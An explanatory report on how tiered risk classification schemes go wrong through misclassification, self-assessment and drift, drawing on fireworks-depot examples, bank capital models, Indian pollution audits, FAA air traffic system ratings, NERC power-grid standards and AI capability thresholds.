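# How tiered risk classification schemes fare when systems change over time

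## What a tiered scheme is and how a rating goes wrong

A tiered risk classification scheme sorts the members of a large group, such as dams, chemical plants, banks or government computers, into a few ranked classes, called tiers, according to how much protection they need. Higher tiers carry stricter safeguards. A regulator, or sometimes an owner, decides which tier a system belongs in, and that decision is the system's rating. US federal agencies, for instance, rate their computer systems low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach would do, and AI developers have rated their models in much the same way since 2023. Because the rating determines the safeguards, a system rated too low has too little protection until someone reviews its rating.

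### The parts of a scheme

Suppose a county licenses fireworks depots in two tiers. A depot storing less than ten tonnes of explosive is in the low tier and needs a steel door and fire extinguishers. A depot storing ten tonnes or more is in the high tier and also needs a blast wall, sprinklers and a night guard. The owner weighs the stock and reports the weight to the county, which asks for a new figure every six months.

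Any tiered scheme has the same four parts as this invented one: a criterion, a rater who applies it, safeguards attached to each tier, and a rule for re-rating. The criterion here, ten tonnes, is a bright-line criterion, meaning a fixed test that anyone with the right instrument can check. Other regimes use megawatts, a bank's assets or the amount of computing used to train an AI model. Some criteria are matters of judgement instead, such as whether a failure would do "serious" or "severe" harm. Re-rating is the later decision that moves a system to another tier or confirms the old one. A re-rating trigger is an event or date that obliges someone to make that decision, and the county uses only dates as triggers.

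One reason to use tiers is that inspectors are scarce. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, start from the observation that regulators usually have more to do than their time and money allow. PHLR, a public health law research programme, reports that the United States' federal workplace safety agency can visit about 1 percent of the country's potentially dangerous workplaces in a year. The other reason is cost. A blast wall around a shed with forty boxes of sparklers would be a waste of money, and a rule requiring one around every fireworks shed would probably close most of them.

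A rating therefore partly reflects how much attention the regulator plans to give. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, write that "low risk" in practice means "low priority", which may not match the danger to people outside the agency. They also describe how money influences ratings even when the rater is a public body. An agency may define only as many high risks as it has staff to handle, or, if higher tiers pay higher fees, it may be tempted to rate more risks as high.

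AI developers have built similar schemes based on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon, at which a developer's framework calls for stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes its own as if-then commitments. The developer normally rates its own models by testing them, but a model may be able to do more than it shows in a given test. Testers therefore have to try to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools, further training or more computing time, which is called elicitation. Even then, tests may not settle whether a model has passed a threshold, as Anthropic found with one of its own. A rating can also change quickly, as when OpenAI re-rated a model for cyber risk during development.

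A depot can end up in the wrong tier in three ways. The first is misclassification, where the rater gets it wrong on the facts available that day. The second is the danger of self-assessment, where the owner, who would have to pay for the blast wall, does the rating or supplies the figures for it and may deliberately understate the risk. The third is drift, where the county's rating is right when it is made but wrong a year later because the depot or something around it has changed. Understated figures also cause misclassification, but they err on the low side, and the owner doesn't want them corrected. Honest mistakes, by contrast, put some depots too high and some too low, and better training or clearer rules should reduce them.

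### Misclassification

Some honest errors come from the rater's choice of unit. Suppose five depots stand along one lane, each with nine tonnes. Each depot belongs in the low tier when rated alone, but a fire that spreads along the lane could burn forty-five tonnes. This is the problem of aggregation, in which the combined risk of many parts can exceed what any one part's rating shows. Black and Baldwin give the example of thousands of farms that each wash a little effluent into the same river. Each farm is a very low risk when rated by site, but the washing is a huge risk when rated as a single activity.

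A system can also go unrated, in which case the scheme assigns it no safeguards. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019) is an audit of how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, rated its computer systems. The auditors found no ratings for 75 websites, 19 systems related to private information and 46 components of larger systems, which staff attributed to a backlog. For the rated systems, the auditors could not tell whether anyone had considered aggregation, because the paperwork did not record it.

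### Self-assessment and the gain from under-rating

The owner's temptation comes down to one line of arithmetic. Let C be the yearly cost that a low rating saves, p the chance in a year that the county detects the false figure, and F the penalty if it does. Under-rating pays when

C > p × F.

Suppose the blast wall, sprinklers and guard cost $40,000 a year, the chance of detection is 5 percent and the fine is $200,000. The expected fine is $10,000, so the owner gains $30,000 a year by giving a false figure. To remove that gain, the county would have to raise the chance of detection to 20 percent or the fine to $800,000. If its inspectors visited only one depot in a hundred each year, the rate for American workplaces, the fine would have to be $4 million, even if every visit exposed the false figure.

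The calculation assumes that the owner cares only about money, knows both p and F, and considers a small chance of a large loss no worse than losing the average amount for certain. It leaves out conscience, reputation and the owner's losses if the depot burns, all of which favour honesty. It also assumes that the owner can pay the fine. A firm with $300,000 in assets loses the same amount whether it is fined $300,000 or $4 million, which limits how far a county can make up for a shortage of inspectors by raising fines.

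Banking offers an unusually clean test of whether real owners behave like this. The international Basel II rules, introduced in Germany in 2007, let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant that the bank had to fund less of the loan with its shareholders' money. The older rules had put loans in a few broad categories with a fixed capital requirement for each. Supervisors approved the new models one loan portfolio at a time, so for some years a single company could have a loan at one bank where the estimate set the capital requirement and a loan at another where it did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that this company would default within a year. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, compared such pairs and found that the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they set the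 capital requirement.

The gap was widest where the inequality predicts, among banks short of capital and for borrowers where a small cut in the estimate saved the most. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safe, which suggests they knew the estimates were too low. The worst underestimates were for loans issued after the reform. Estimates for existing loans changed little when those loans moved to the new system, so the banks apparently did not simply alter the numbers by hand. Behn and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its accuracy once something valuable depends on it.

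An outside auditor may not correct a wrong rating if the rated company pays for the audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent engineers repeat the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, while only 19 percent of plants were actually in that range. The same pattern could appear wherever a tier has a bright-line criterion.

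The researchers then randomly chose 233 of 473 plants to be audited under different rules. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random, received a fixed fee from a common pool, knew that engineers would recheck a fifth of their readings, and in the second year earned a bonus for accuracy. False passes fell by 80 percent, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference came from the rules rather than the auditors. It is harder to say which rule had the most effect, since the trial changed several at the same time.

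### Drift

Drift needs no dishonesty and no mistake. It comes in three forms, and the county's six-monthly weighing would catch only one of them.

The system itself may change. The owner may stop selling sparklers and start storing professional display shells, which do far more damage per tonne, or the careful manager may retire. Black and Baldwin separate activities that are low risk because they could not do much harm from those that are low risk only because someone manages them well. A low rating that depends on good management can become wrong without any visible change to the site.

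The scale may change: business is good, and eight tonnes become sixteen. A bright-line criterion handles this form best, provided somebody takes the reading.

A rating can also become wrong when a site's surroundings change. If a school opens across the road, a fire at the site could do far more harm, even though nothing inside the fence has changed and the scale gives the same reading as before. The owner may not know about the school and may have no duty to report it.

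Many regimes therefore add event triggers to the calendar, usually worded in terms of important changes. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, from the older rules for companies that sell cloud computing to the US government, borrows a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security guidance. A change is significant if it is "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". The party that decides what counts as likely and substantive is often the one that would bear the cost of a new review. In OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a wiki page of remarks on a draft of the guidance, a reviewer complained that many agencies had stopped treating any change as significant, largely to avoid repeating the approval process. That is one person's impression, though it is what we would expect from the under-rating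 inequality.

A low rating can also delay its own correction. Federal guidance calls for reviewing each computer system's rating at least every three years. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, auditors could confirm this for 32 of 37 systems. Staff had skipped three of the other five because those were already rated low, and systems that were rated higher or not yet rated came first. That choice is easy to defend when time is short, but the recorded ratings don't show which low-rated systems now belong in a higher tier.

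Black and Baldwin call the wider habit "model myopia", in which officials grow attached to the indicators they already use and stop seeing risks that those indicators leave out. A 2005 British government review recommended that inspectors make a small share of their visits at random to check the ratings. Black and Baldwin think this helps only if the inspectors also put the usual checklist aside.

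### How much margin growth demands

When the quantity that drives the risk is growing steadily, the damage from a slow review is easy to work out. The correction lag is the time from the moment a rating becomes wrong until the safeguards of the right tier are in place. In the worst case a depot outgrows its tier the day after a review. It then waits a full review interval before anyone notices, and longer while the owner builds the wall. Call that whole period L months, and suppose the stock doubles every T months. By the time the wall is up, the stock has grown by a factor of

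2^(L/T).

The county reviews depots every six months and allows six more months for building, so L is 12. If the fireworks trade is growing fast and T is 6, the factor is four. A depot just short of ten tonnes on the day of its review could hold nearly forty before it has a blast wall. If ten tonnes is the most that a steel door and extinguishers can safely cover, the county has to set the threshold at two and a half tonnes.

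This assumes that growth is steady, that risk depends on a single quantity, that each review finds the true figure, and that the owner keeps adding stock while the wall goes up. The last assumption is the easiest to change. If the county can freeze a depot's stock on the day of the review, only the six-month interval counts and the factor drops to two. The margin also makes every depot between two and a half and ten tonnes pay for a wall it does not yet need, including depots that will never grow. More frequent reviews avoid that cost but take more of the inspectors' time, and the scarcity of inspectors was the reason for having tiers.

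Testers have measured AI capabilities doubling about every six months, a pace that would be extraordinary for changes to a dam or a fireworks depot. They usually measure capability by time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR (2026), the organisation's account of its updated test suite, gives a doubling time of around seven months for software tasks between 2019 and 2025. For cyber tasks, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a doubling time of 8 months as estimated in November 2025 and 4.7 months as estimated the following February. Two later models exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety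 researchers find* reports a figure of 5.7 months since 2024 from the firm Lyptus Research.

| Estimate | Doubling time T | Margin if L = 12 months | Margin if L = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| METR, software, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Lyptus Research, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 | 2.4 |

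These margins are in hours of task length, which is at best a stand-in for danger. A model that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as harmful, and a single new model can jump well past the trend. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Testing adds to L as well. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and Anthropic reports that more powerful models were available before some of its longer studies of biological risk finished.

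### Where the cases come from

Most of the evidence on how ratings fare over time comes from six older cases: air traffic control computers, the power grid, chemical plants, dams, the Boeing 737 MAX and Silicon Valley Bank. This report uses them because each left a public record detailed enough to show what the rating was, who gave it and what changed afterwards. That biases the selection toward failures, because investigators write long reports about them, while an engineer who notices new houses below a dam and moves it up a tier in time leaves only a line in a database. Over-rating hardly appears either, since an owner who pays for an unnecessary wall doesn't make the news.

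So the six cases can show how a rating goes wrong and how long it stays wrong, but not how often. Counting disasters would not settle that either because, as Black and Baldwin point out, when a risk does not materialise it is hard to tell good regulation from luck. The German loan data and the Gujarat trial avoid the selection bias of the six cases, since nobody picked those banks or plants for having failed. No disaster prompted the Tennessee Valley audit either. It was routine, and it found that most of the ratings it checked had been reviewed on time.

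## Air traffic control systems that were rated too low for more than a decade

The rules behind the Tennessee Valley audit cover almost every computer system in the US government, including those the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to direct air traffic. Auditors told the FAA in 2006 that it had put its air traffic systems in too low a tier. The agency began moving them to a higher tier in 2017, but by 2026 it had not installed all the safeguards that tier requires.

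### How a federal agency rates a computer system

A 2002 law required NIST to write a common rating method for federal agencies, which NIST published in 2004 as *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199). An agency rates the potential harm from each of three kinds of loss as low, moderate or high. These are loss of confidentiality (outsiders read the information), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) and availability (the system is down when people need it). In NIST's examples, the harm is moderate if the agency could still do its main jobs, but much less effectively. It is high if the agency could no longer do one of them, or if people could die.

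One of NIST's worked examples is a power plant whose control system manages the electricity supply of a large military base. The system holds live sensor readings and routine office records. The plant's managers rate each type of information separately and then take the highest rating in each column.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | not applicable | high | high |
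| Office records | low | low | low |
| Control system | low | high | high |

The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak could also expose how the control system itself works. The overall tier is the highest of the three ratings, so this system is high. In symbols,

tier = max over all t and k of impact(t, k),

where t runs over the types of information and k over the three kinds of loss.

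Taking the maximum means that one sensitive item sets the rating for the whole system, even if the rest of its information is routine. But the maximum doesn't add harms together, so a system with a hundred moderate items is still rated moderate. The rating also depends on where the agency draws the system's boundary. NIST defines a system as "a discrete set of information resources", which leaves the agency some choice. If the plant kept its office records on a separate system, that system would be rated low.

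*Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) gives NIST's detailed advice on using the method. Besides the three-yearly review, agencies should reconsider a rating after a significant change to the system or to the work it supports. Changes in the work are easy to miss when the software stays the same but more of the agency's work comes to depend on it. A new method of attack doesn't change a FIPS 199 rating, because the rating measures only how much harm a loss would do. Agencies are meant to weigh threats separately.

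### Eleven years without a high rating

The FAA belongs to the Department of Transportation, whose Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) audits the department's computer security every year. DOT OIG's *Information Security Program* (2006) objected that the systems used to direct air traffic were rated only moderate. The auditors also checked 14 systems from across the department and reported that six were rated too low and none too high. If honest mistakes were equally likely in either direction, all six would be too low about one time in 64. The result fits the incentive to under-rate systems, although the auditors may have been looking mainly for low ratings. Because the ratings were so inconsistent, the auditors left the number of systems in each tier out of that year's submission to the White House budget office.

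A year later, little had changed. DOT OIG's *Information Security Program* (2007) reported that the FAA rated none of its nearly 100 air traffic systems high. Yet the President had designated air traffic control as critical national infrastructure, and the department's chief information officer had drafted a policy that put systems supporting such infrastructure in the high tier. NIST also used air traffic control as an example of a high-impact system. The FAA did rate 19 other systems high, but most were administrative, such as the procurement system and several local office networks.

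Those 19 systems are hard to reconcile with a purely financial explanation, because the FAA had accepted the cost of the high tier for its purchasing software. Still, controls are probably much easier to add to an office network than to old equipment that has to run day and night, so a high rating may have cost far more for the air traffic systems.

Ratings for systems holding personal information, such as Social Security numbers, improved much faster over the same year. Department policy required at least a moderate rating for these systems. In 2006, 28 of the department's 100 were rated too low or not rated at all. By 2007, 11 of 110 were rated too low. To check that rule, an auditor only has to see whether a system holds personal information and how it is rated, without judging how bad a breach would be. The rule for critical infrastructure was nearly as simple, but it was still a draft,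 and it would have put the FAA in a more expensive tier.

After the 2007 audit, senior officials of the FAA and the department agreed to review every air traffic system individually as a priority for the 2008 fiscal year, but the ratings stayed at low or moderate for almost another decade. In the meantime, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found significant security weaknesses in the same systems. GAO's *Information Security* lists failings in how the FAA identified users, encrypted sensitive data and kept intruders out.

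### Whether backups justify a lower rating

The FAA accepted that air traffic control as a whole belonged in the high tier. But it rated each system individually, and it argued that losing any one of them would not have a severe impact because their functions overlapped.

Aggregation is a harder problem here than with the row of fireworks depots, because neighbouring air traffic systems are supposed to reduce the harm if one fails, whereas neighbouring depots add to the danger of a fire. The argument that other systems limit the harm is partly right as engineering. If a second radar covers the same sky, losing the first does little harm, and ratings under FIPS 199 depend on the harm from losing a particular system.

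How much a backup helps depends on whether the two systems can fail together. Let p be the chance that one system goes down, and q the chance that its backup is also down when that happens. Controllers then lose both with probability

p × q.

Suppose p is 1 percent. If the systems fail independently, q is also 1 percent, and the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if both run the same flawed software, an attacker who has broken into one may have a 50 percent chance of breaking into the other. That makes q 50 percent and the chance of losing both 1 in 200, fifty times higher. A backup protects well against a burnt-out circuit board but much less well against someone trying to disable both systems. FIPS 199 is about breaches of security, so deliberate attack is the relevant case, as it is in the power grid, where someone could attack many low-impact systems at once.

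The argument is also circular, because each system's moderate rating assumes that the other can take over. Neither system then gets the stronger protection that might keep at least one of them running.

The FAA had not done the work needed to show that q was small. DOT OIG noted that nobody had assessed how losing one en route center, a facility that guides aircraft between airports, would affect the rest of the country. The centers rely on their neighbours, so the effects of losing each one could spread differently. The FAA's plan allowed up to three weeks to restore 80 percent of a failed center's capabilities. The best available evidence against the ratings was a security incident in the 2006 financial year that forced the FAA to shut down part of its air traffic systems. Anyone who judged the ratings by the FAA's annual performance report to Congress would have missed this evidence, because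 the FAA said there that no successful cyber event had significantly degraded its service.

In January 2023 a corrupted file disabled the system that sends safety notices to pilots. According to FDD's *Audit Finds Federal Aviation Administration Delinquent in Cybersecurity Practices* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, the outage caused the first nationwide halt to departures since September 11, 2001, and delayed nearly 10,000 flights. A contractor's error caused the outage, and a higher security rating might not have prevented it. It is also weak evidence of how well radars or radios back one another up. But it showed that losing a single FAA system could stop departures across the country.

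The inspector general told the FAA that agencies must consider the national impact of a failure, and that any air traffic system operating nationally should therefore be rated high if its failure would have "a negative impact". The first point is sound, since NIST tells agencies to apply its definitions in the context of "the overall national interest". The second is too broad, because NIST reserves the high tier for severe or catastrophic harm, and even a fault that delays a few flights has a negative impact. The inspector general also did not address the FAA's claim about backups. If a backup does take over, losing the first system does little harm, even nationally.

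A better test would be whether one attack or fault could disable a system together with its backups. If it could, they all belong in the tier of the function they share. The owner of a single system usually can't tell, because the answer depends on other people's systems, so someone responsible for the whole network has to take part in the rating.

### The re-rating and the appeals

In August 2017, the FAA told program managers in its air traffic arm that 61 systems would move from low or moderate to high, according to DOT OIG's *Audit Initiated of FAA's System Security Re-Categorizations*. AIN's *Govt Watchdog Finds Security Gaps in Key ATC Systems* (2026) reports that the change followed earlier audits by the inspector general and GAO. In January 2018, many system owners appealed to a board the FAA had set up. After the appeals, 50 of the 61 systems were in the high tier.

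The board heard objections from owners who thought a rating was too high. The auditors who thought the earlier ratings were too low had no similar board and could only repeat their criticism. An appeals process that only owners use can correct only ratings that are too high, so even a fair board will tend to move systems down. Even so, some or all of the eleven systems that stayed out of the high tier may have belonged in a lower one. By August 2021 the number of high systems had fallen again, to 45. The public summary of DOT OIG's audit that month doesn't explain the fall, and the department withheld sensitive parts of the full report.

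The outcome is still strong evidence against the FAA's original position, because most of the systems under review ended up in the high tier even though their owners had a chance to object. But it doesn't support rating every part as high as the whole. AVweb's *FAA Audit* mentions a 2024 GAO review that covered 138 air traffic control systems. If GAO and the FAA count systems in roughly the same way, about a third of them are now rated high.

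### Waiting for the safeguards

Re-rating a system does not make it safer until someone installs the safeguards the new rating requires. Four years after the FAA announced the re-rating, the inspector general found that the agency was not holding system owners responsible for fixing missing high-tier protections, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General finds weaknesses with FAA's security controls for high-impact systems* (2026).

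The inspector general re-examined the 45 systems in an audit published in April 2026. The high tier required 16,245 security controls across them, and the FAA had not fully implemented 1,836 (11.3 percent), an average of about 41 per system. The required protections include penetration testing, in which authorized experts try to break in, and checks on suppliers. MeriTalk reports that 38 of the 45 systems lacked updated documentation for their controls. Staff had marked some controls as finished when they did not meet the requirements.

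The count of 1,836 comes from the FAA's own system records, which contain those false entries, so the real shortfall could be larger. It could also be smaller, because outdated records may omit work that engineers have completed. Part of the difficulty is that the requirements have changed. Fifteen of the systems were still following an older edition of NIST's catalogue of controls, so their owners had to catch up with a new edition while working through the old one.

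The FAA blamed a lack of money, technical limits and the complexity of its operations. It said many systems would need major changes or complete replacement, according to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*. That is believable, since GAO's 2024 review found 105 of the 138 air traffic systems unsustainable. It also means that acting on a rating would probably be much cheaper while engineers are still designing a system than decades later.

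The FAA promised to carry out the inspector general's four recommendations by December 31, 2026. They are to identify the missing controls, study the consequences of going without them, write plans with deadlines, and keep accurate records. The recommendations don't include installing the controls, so the FAA could meet the 2026 deadline with some still missing.

The FAA took almost eleven years after the 2006 audit to decide to move the systems to a higher tier, and the April 2026 audit, eight years and eight months after that decision, still found gaps. The correction lag was therefore more than 19 years by then, nearly half of it after the decision. The true figure is probably a little longer, since the ratings were presumably wrong before the auditors noticed. Faster reviews would have shortened only the time before the decision. For the period after it, the inspector general's 2021 recommendations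 included reducing the risks by other means until the high-tier controls were ready.

The FAA missed security reviews even for systems rated high-impact, its top tier, whereas at the Tennessee Valley Authority a low rating was a reason to postpone a review. The FAA's handbook requires a security assessment before a system goes into use, a partial one every year and a full one every three years. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) examined eight FAA systems and found only one with a current assessment. Three high-impact systems had missed their annual assessments, and two others were in use but had never received an initial authorization.

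The FAA has also been slow to monitor its systems for intruders. The same GAO auditors cite a 2024 finding that 62 of 85 groups of airspace systems had no near real-time monitoring because of concerns about air traffic and safety. By mid-2026, according to FAA officials, 20 of the 62 had it, one was out of service, six were unsuitable and 35 were still waiting for it. New threats add to the backlog without changing any rating. A second GAO report, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), found that the FAA had identified the danger of attackers jamming or faking radio signals but had not completed the risk assessments or updated the security documents needed to deal with it.

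### Unrated connections and incomplete lists

Other agencies have had trouble with the same rating method. The Tennessee Valley Authority's own policy left out the three-year limit on reviews and told staff only to revisit ratings as systems developed, especially after significant changes. That may help explain why staff felt free to put off reviewing the low-rated systems.

The TVA Office of the Inspector General also examined the connections of ten systems that support critical infrastructure. NIST's guidance asks agencies to consider connected systems, because a minor system may be very important if a major one relies on its data. Staff had done this properly for four of the ten. For three others, they recorded that connections existed but didn't identify the connected systems. Two more had lists of connected systems, but nobody had ever rated some of the systems listed. The auditors could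 not confirm the connections of the last one. Nobody can fully apply the test of whether several systems might fail together unless each connected system has a rating.

The power company's staff also told the auditors that they had concentrated on keeping data available rather than on keeping systems running. A plant may have perfect copies of every sensor reading and still be unable to control its equipment. FIPS 199 makes this mistake easier to make because NIST assumed, for simplicity, that rating the information in a system also covers the harm from losing its functions. The later guidance corrects for this by having raters consider critical functions and a catastrophic loss of the whole system, but the auditors found no record that the power company's staff had done so.

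At the National Archives, auditors had trouble establishing which systems existed. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Information System Inventory* (2016) describes a central list of 67 systems that gave no rating for 47 of them. When the auditors surveyed the agency's offices, staff named 142 systems, though some may not have belonged on the list and the auditors did not fully verify the answers. Most offices gave ratings for their systems, including many ratings missing from the central list. Some owners told the auditors they had used their best judgement to choose the ratings.

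The archives had a spreadsheet to guide such decisions, but it omitted some information types for which NIST publishes recommended ratings. Owners with those types of data had no rating to look up in it. Because a system takes the rating of its most sensitive information, a single omission could put the system in the wrong tier. Even the agency's main network had two ratings, low on the central list and moderate according to the office that managed both the network and the list.

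## Electricity companies deciding which of their assets were critical

The first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American power grid relied on personal judgement, as some system owners at the National Archives had. Each company decided which of its plants, substations and control centers were critical, and most decided that none were. Regulators later replaced these judgements with fixed criteria, which made the ratings more consistent. But owners could now design their systems to stay below a numerical threshold, and most equipment ended up in a low tier whose safeguards regulators were still strengthening in 2026.

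### A list that could be empty

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops standards with the industry, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator, approves them or orders changes. FERC approved the first eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in January 2008. They replaced a voluntary standard under which, according to FERC, companies certified the security of their own control centers.

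The first of the eight standards, CIP-002, determined how far the other seven applied. Each company wrote its own "risk-based" method for judging its assets and used it once a year to list the critical ones, those whose loss would affect the reliability or operability of the high-voltage grid. It then listed the critical cyber assets, the computers and networks that the critical assets needed to run. A computer counted only if someone could reach it through certain kinds of network or by dialling in. The other standards, covering matters such as staff training, network boundaries and recovery plans, protected only the assets on this second list.

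The companies assessed their own assets and also chose the threshold at which an asset counted as critical and needed protection. FERC saw the danger in this from the start, and when it approved the standards it told NERC to provide guidance on the method and arrange for outsiders to review the lists of critical assets.

NERC's *Security Guideline for the Electricity Sector* (2009), which was not binding, advised companies to assume that an attack would happen and consider only its consequences, much as federal agencies do under FIPS 199. A company could list no critical assets. But NERC told companies in a footnote not to choose criteria that ruled out all generation, which suggests that it thought some might.

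### The 2009 letter

NERC surveyed electricity companies on their lists of critical assets for July to December 2008. Its chief security officer, Michael Assante, sent the industry the results in April 2009 in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*. Only 31 percent of the unaffiliated companies that responded had named a critical asset, and only 23 percent had named a critical cyber asset (Assante, 2009). Among companies that owned or operated power plants, 29 percent had named a critical asset, compared with just under 63 percent of those that owned transmission lines and substations.

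Assante first offered an innocent explanation, that most companies registered with NERC are small and own nothing that would deserve the highest protection. The survey counted companies rather than megawatts, so even an honest industry could have produced a low percentage. NERC later estimated that only about 146 generators in the United States would meet a size test of 1,500 megawatts, so if there are many hundreds of generating companies, most of them can't own one.

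The under-rating inequality from the fireworks example, C > p × F, suggests that some companies deliberately left critical assets off their lists to save money. A short list saved a company the cost, C, of complying with seven standards. The chance of detection, p, was low because compliance audits did not begin until July 2009. The penalty, F, was unclear. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011) noted that the penalty scale NERC was carrying over from the previous version had a severe grade for making no list, but no grade for leaving a critical asset off it. A company could also defend an omission by citing its own method. FERC proposed adding the missing grade and approved the scale with modifications in 2012.

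Assante did not accuse anyone of cheating. Most of his letter is about a third explanation, the habits of power engineers. They design the grid to keep working after the worst single failure, so very few components look critical individually. The FAA reached a similar conclusion about its air traffic systems. But an attacker might manipulate every device in one or more substations at once, and could make equipment do harm as well as switch it off. Assante asked companies to redo their lists with such an attacker in mind.

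The letter also suggested that companies assume all their assets were critical and remove one from the list only after showing that it was not. Many companies appeared to have started by assuming that nothing was critical and then added assets. Both approaches would produce the same list if companies had complete information, but Assante's protects assets that nobody has studied, while the other leaves them unprotected. His approach also gives owners a reason to pay for studying them.

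### What NERC found on a closer look

In 2010, NERC asked companies how they identified their critical assets. It concluded that their methods generally failed to identify all of them. The lists also varied from region to region in ways NERC could not easily explain. FERC compared the companies' lists with what a set of fixed criteria would produce, to see how much the companies had left out.

| Critical assets | Companies' own methods | Fixed criteria |
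|---|---|---|
| Substations of 300 kilovolts and above | 50 percent | 70 percent |
| Substations of 500 kilovolts and above | 270 | 437 |
| Control centers | 425 | 553 |

The middle row is the most informative because the fixed criteria classified every substation of 500 kilovolts or more as critical. If 437 is close to the full number, companies had left out more than a third of the largest substations in the country. Some of those omissions may have been correct. The utility NV Energy later objected that some of its 500-kilovolt equipment served the end of a single line and was not essential to the wider grid.

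The incentive explanation fits other parts of the comparison less well. The fixed criteria covered more of the largest plants but less generation below 300 megavolt-amperes (roughly 300 megawatts), so some companies had been protecting small generators that the new rules would not require them to protect. An industry concerned only with saving money probably would not have done that. Confusion about what "critical" meant probably explains part of the pattern, and cost may explain why companies left out so many large and expensive sites.

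### Seventeen fixed criteria

In February 2011, NERC proposed version 4 of the standards, which replaced the companies' methods with 17 bright-line criteria based on measures such as megawatts and voltage. FERC approved it in April 2012. It argued mainly that uniform criteria are easier to audit and that, because companies share a grid, one with a careless method could expose its neighbours to attack, however strict their own methods were.

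Most of the industry supported the change, but several companies objected. Hydro-Québec argued that megawatts and volts don't show whether the grid depends on a particular asset, and wanted to keep the old methods alongside the new criteria. FERC replied that NERC had given adequate technical reasons for the numbers. FERC itself worried that attackers could use a published threshold to learn which kinds of equipment had no mandatory protection.

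A few criteria did not depend on size. One covered any plant that grid planners had found necessary to keep the system stable. The planners make that finding under other reliability standards, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. This separation is useful because risk estimates can fall once they have regulatory consequences, as German banks' default estimates did when they were used to set capital requirements. Grid operators asked for a way for plant owners to challenge the planners' findings, but FERC refused, so version 4 had no equivalent of the FAA board that heard only requests for lower ratings.

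The grid operator MISO warned that owners might shut such plants down before anyone could designate them as critical. The regulator, FERC, disagreed in *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), but said it would consider letting owners charge customers for the cost of compliance. It had already conditionally accepted one such plan. Passing on the cost reduces what an owner gains from a low rating, without requiring more inspectors or larger fines.

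### Staying under 1,500 megawatts

A power plant is critical if its units together could produce at least 1,500 megawatts at any time in the past year. Within such a plant, a computer counts only if units share it and its failure or misuse could, within 15 minutes, affect units totalling 1,500 megawatts or more. NERC took the 1,500-megawatt threshold from the largest reserves that grid operators keep ready in case a major source of power suddenly fails. Generators above the threshold held 29 percent of the country's capacity.

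Suppose a plant has four units of 450 megawatts each, or 1,800 in total. If one control system runs all four, an attacker who takes it over can affect 1,800 megawatts at once, so the system is critical. Now suppose the owner replaces it with two separate systems that each run two units. Each can affect only 900 megawatts, and neither is critical. In general, a plant of G megawatts gets under the line if its owner can divide the controls into k equal parts, where

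k > G / 1,500.

A plant of 1,800 megawatts needs to be split into two parts. One of 3,000 needs three, because each half would still be at the 1,500-megawatt threshold. Any other computer that all the units share must also pass the 15-minute test. NERC gives the example of a system that controls the coal supply, which passes because the plant can run for a while without new coal.

Engineers were discussing this option soon after FERC approved version 4. Dale Peterson's *Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* (2012) describes owners "carving up the control systems" of large plants. Peterson, a specialist in the security of industrial controls, warned that owners would be trading an expensive but predictable compliance process for the much more open-ended job of analysing their own systems. How many owners went through with it is less clear.

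The owner of a divided plant reports the truth, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, and the plant really has changed. As with the FAA's backups, whether it is safer now depends on q, the chance that the second system fails once the first has.

In an invented example, an attacker has a 1 percent chance per year of taking over a control system with the stricter safeguards and a 3 percent chance without them. If one protected system runs the whole plant, the chance of losing the plant is 1 percent. If two unprotected systems each run half, the chance of losing the whole plant is 3 percent times q, where q is the chance that an attacker who takes over one system also takes over the other. If the two have different software, passwords and staff, q might be 10 percent, which makes the chance of losing everything 0.3 percent. If they are copies of the same system, q might be 50 percent and the chance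 1.5 percent, which is worse than before the split. The split reduces the chance of losing the whole plant only if q is below one third. Whether the two systems are different or identical, the chance of losing at least half the plant rises from 1 percent to around 5 percent.

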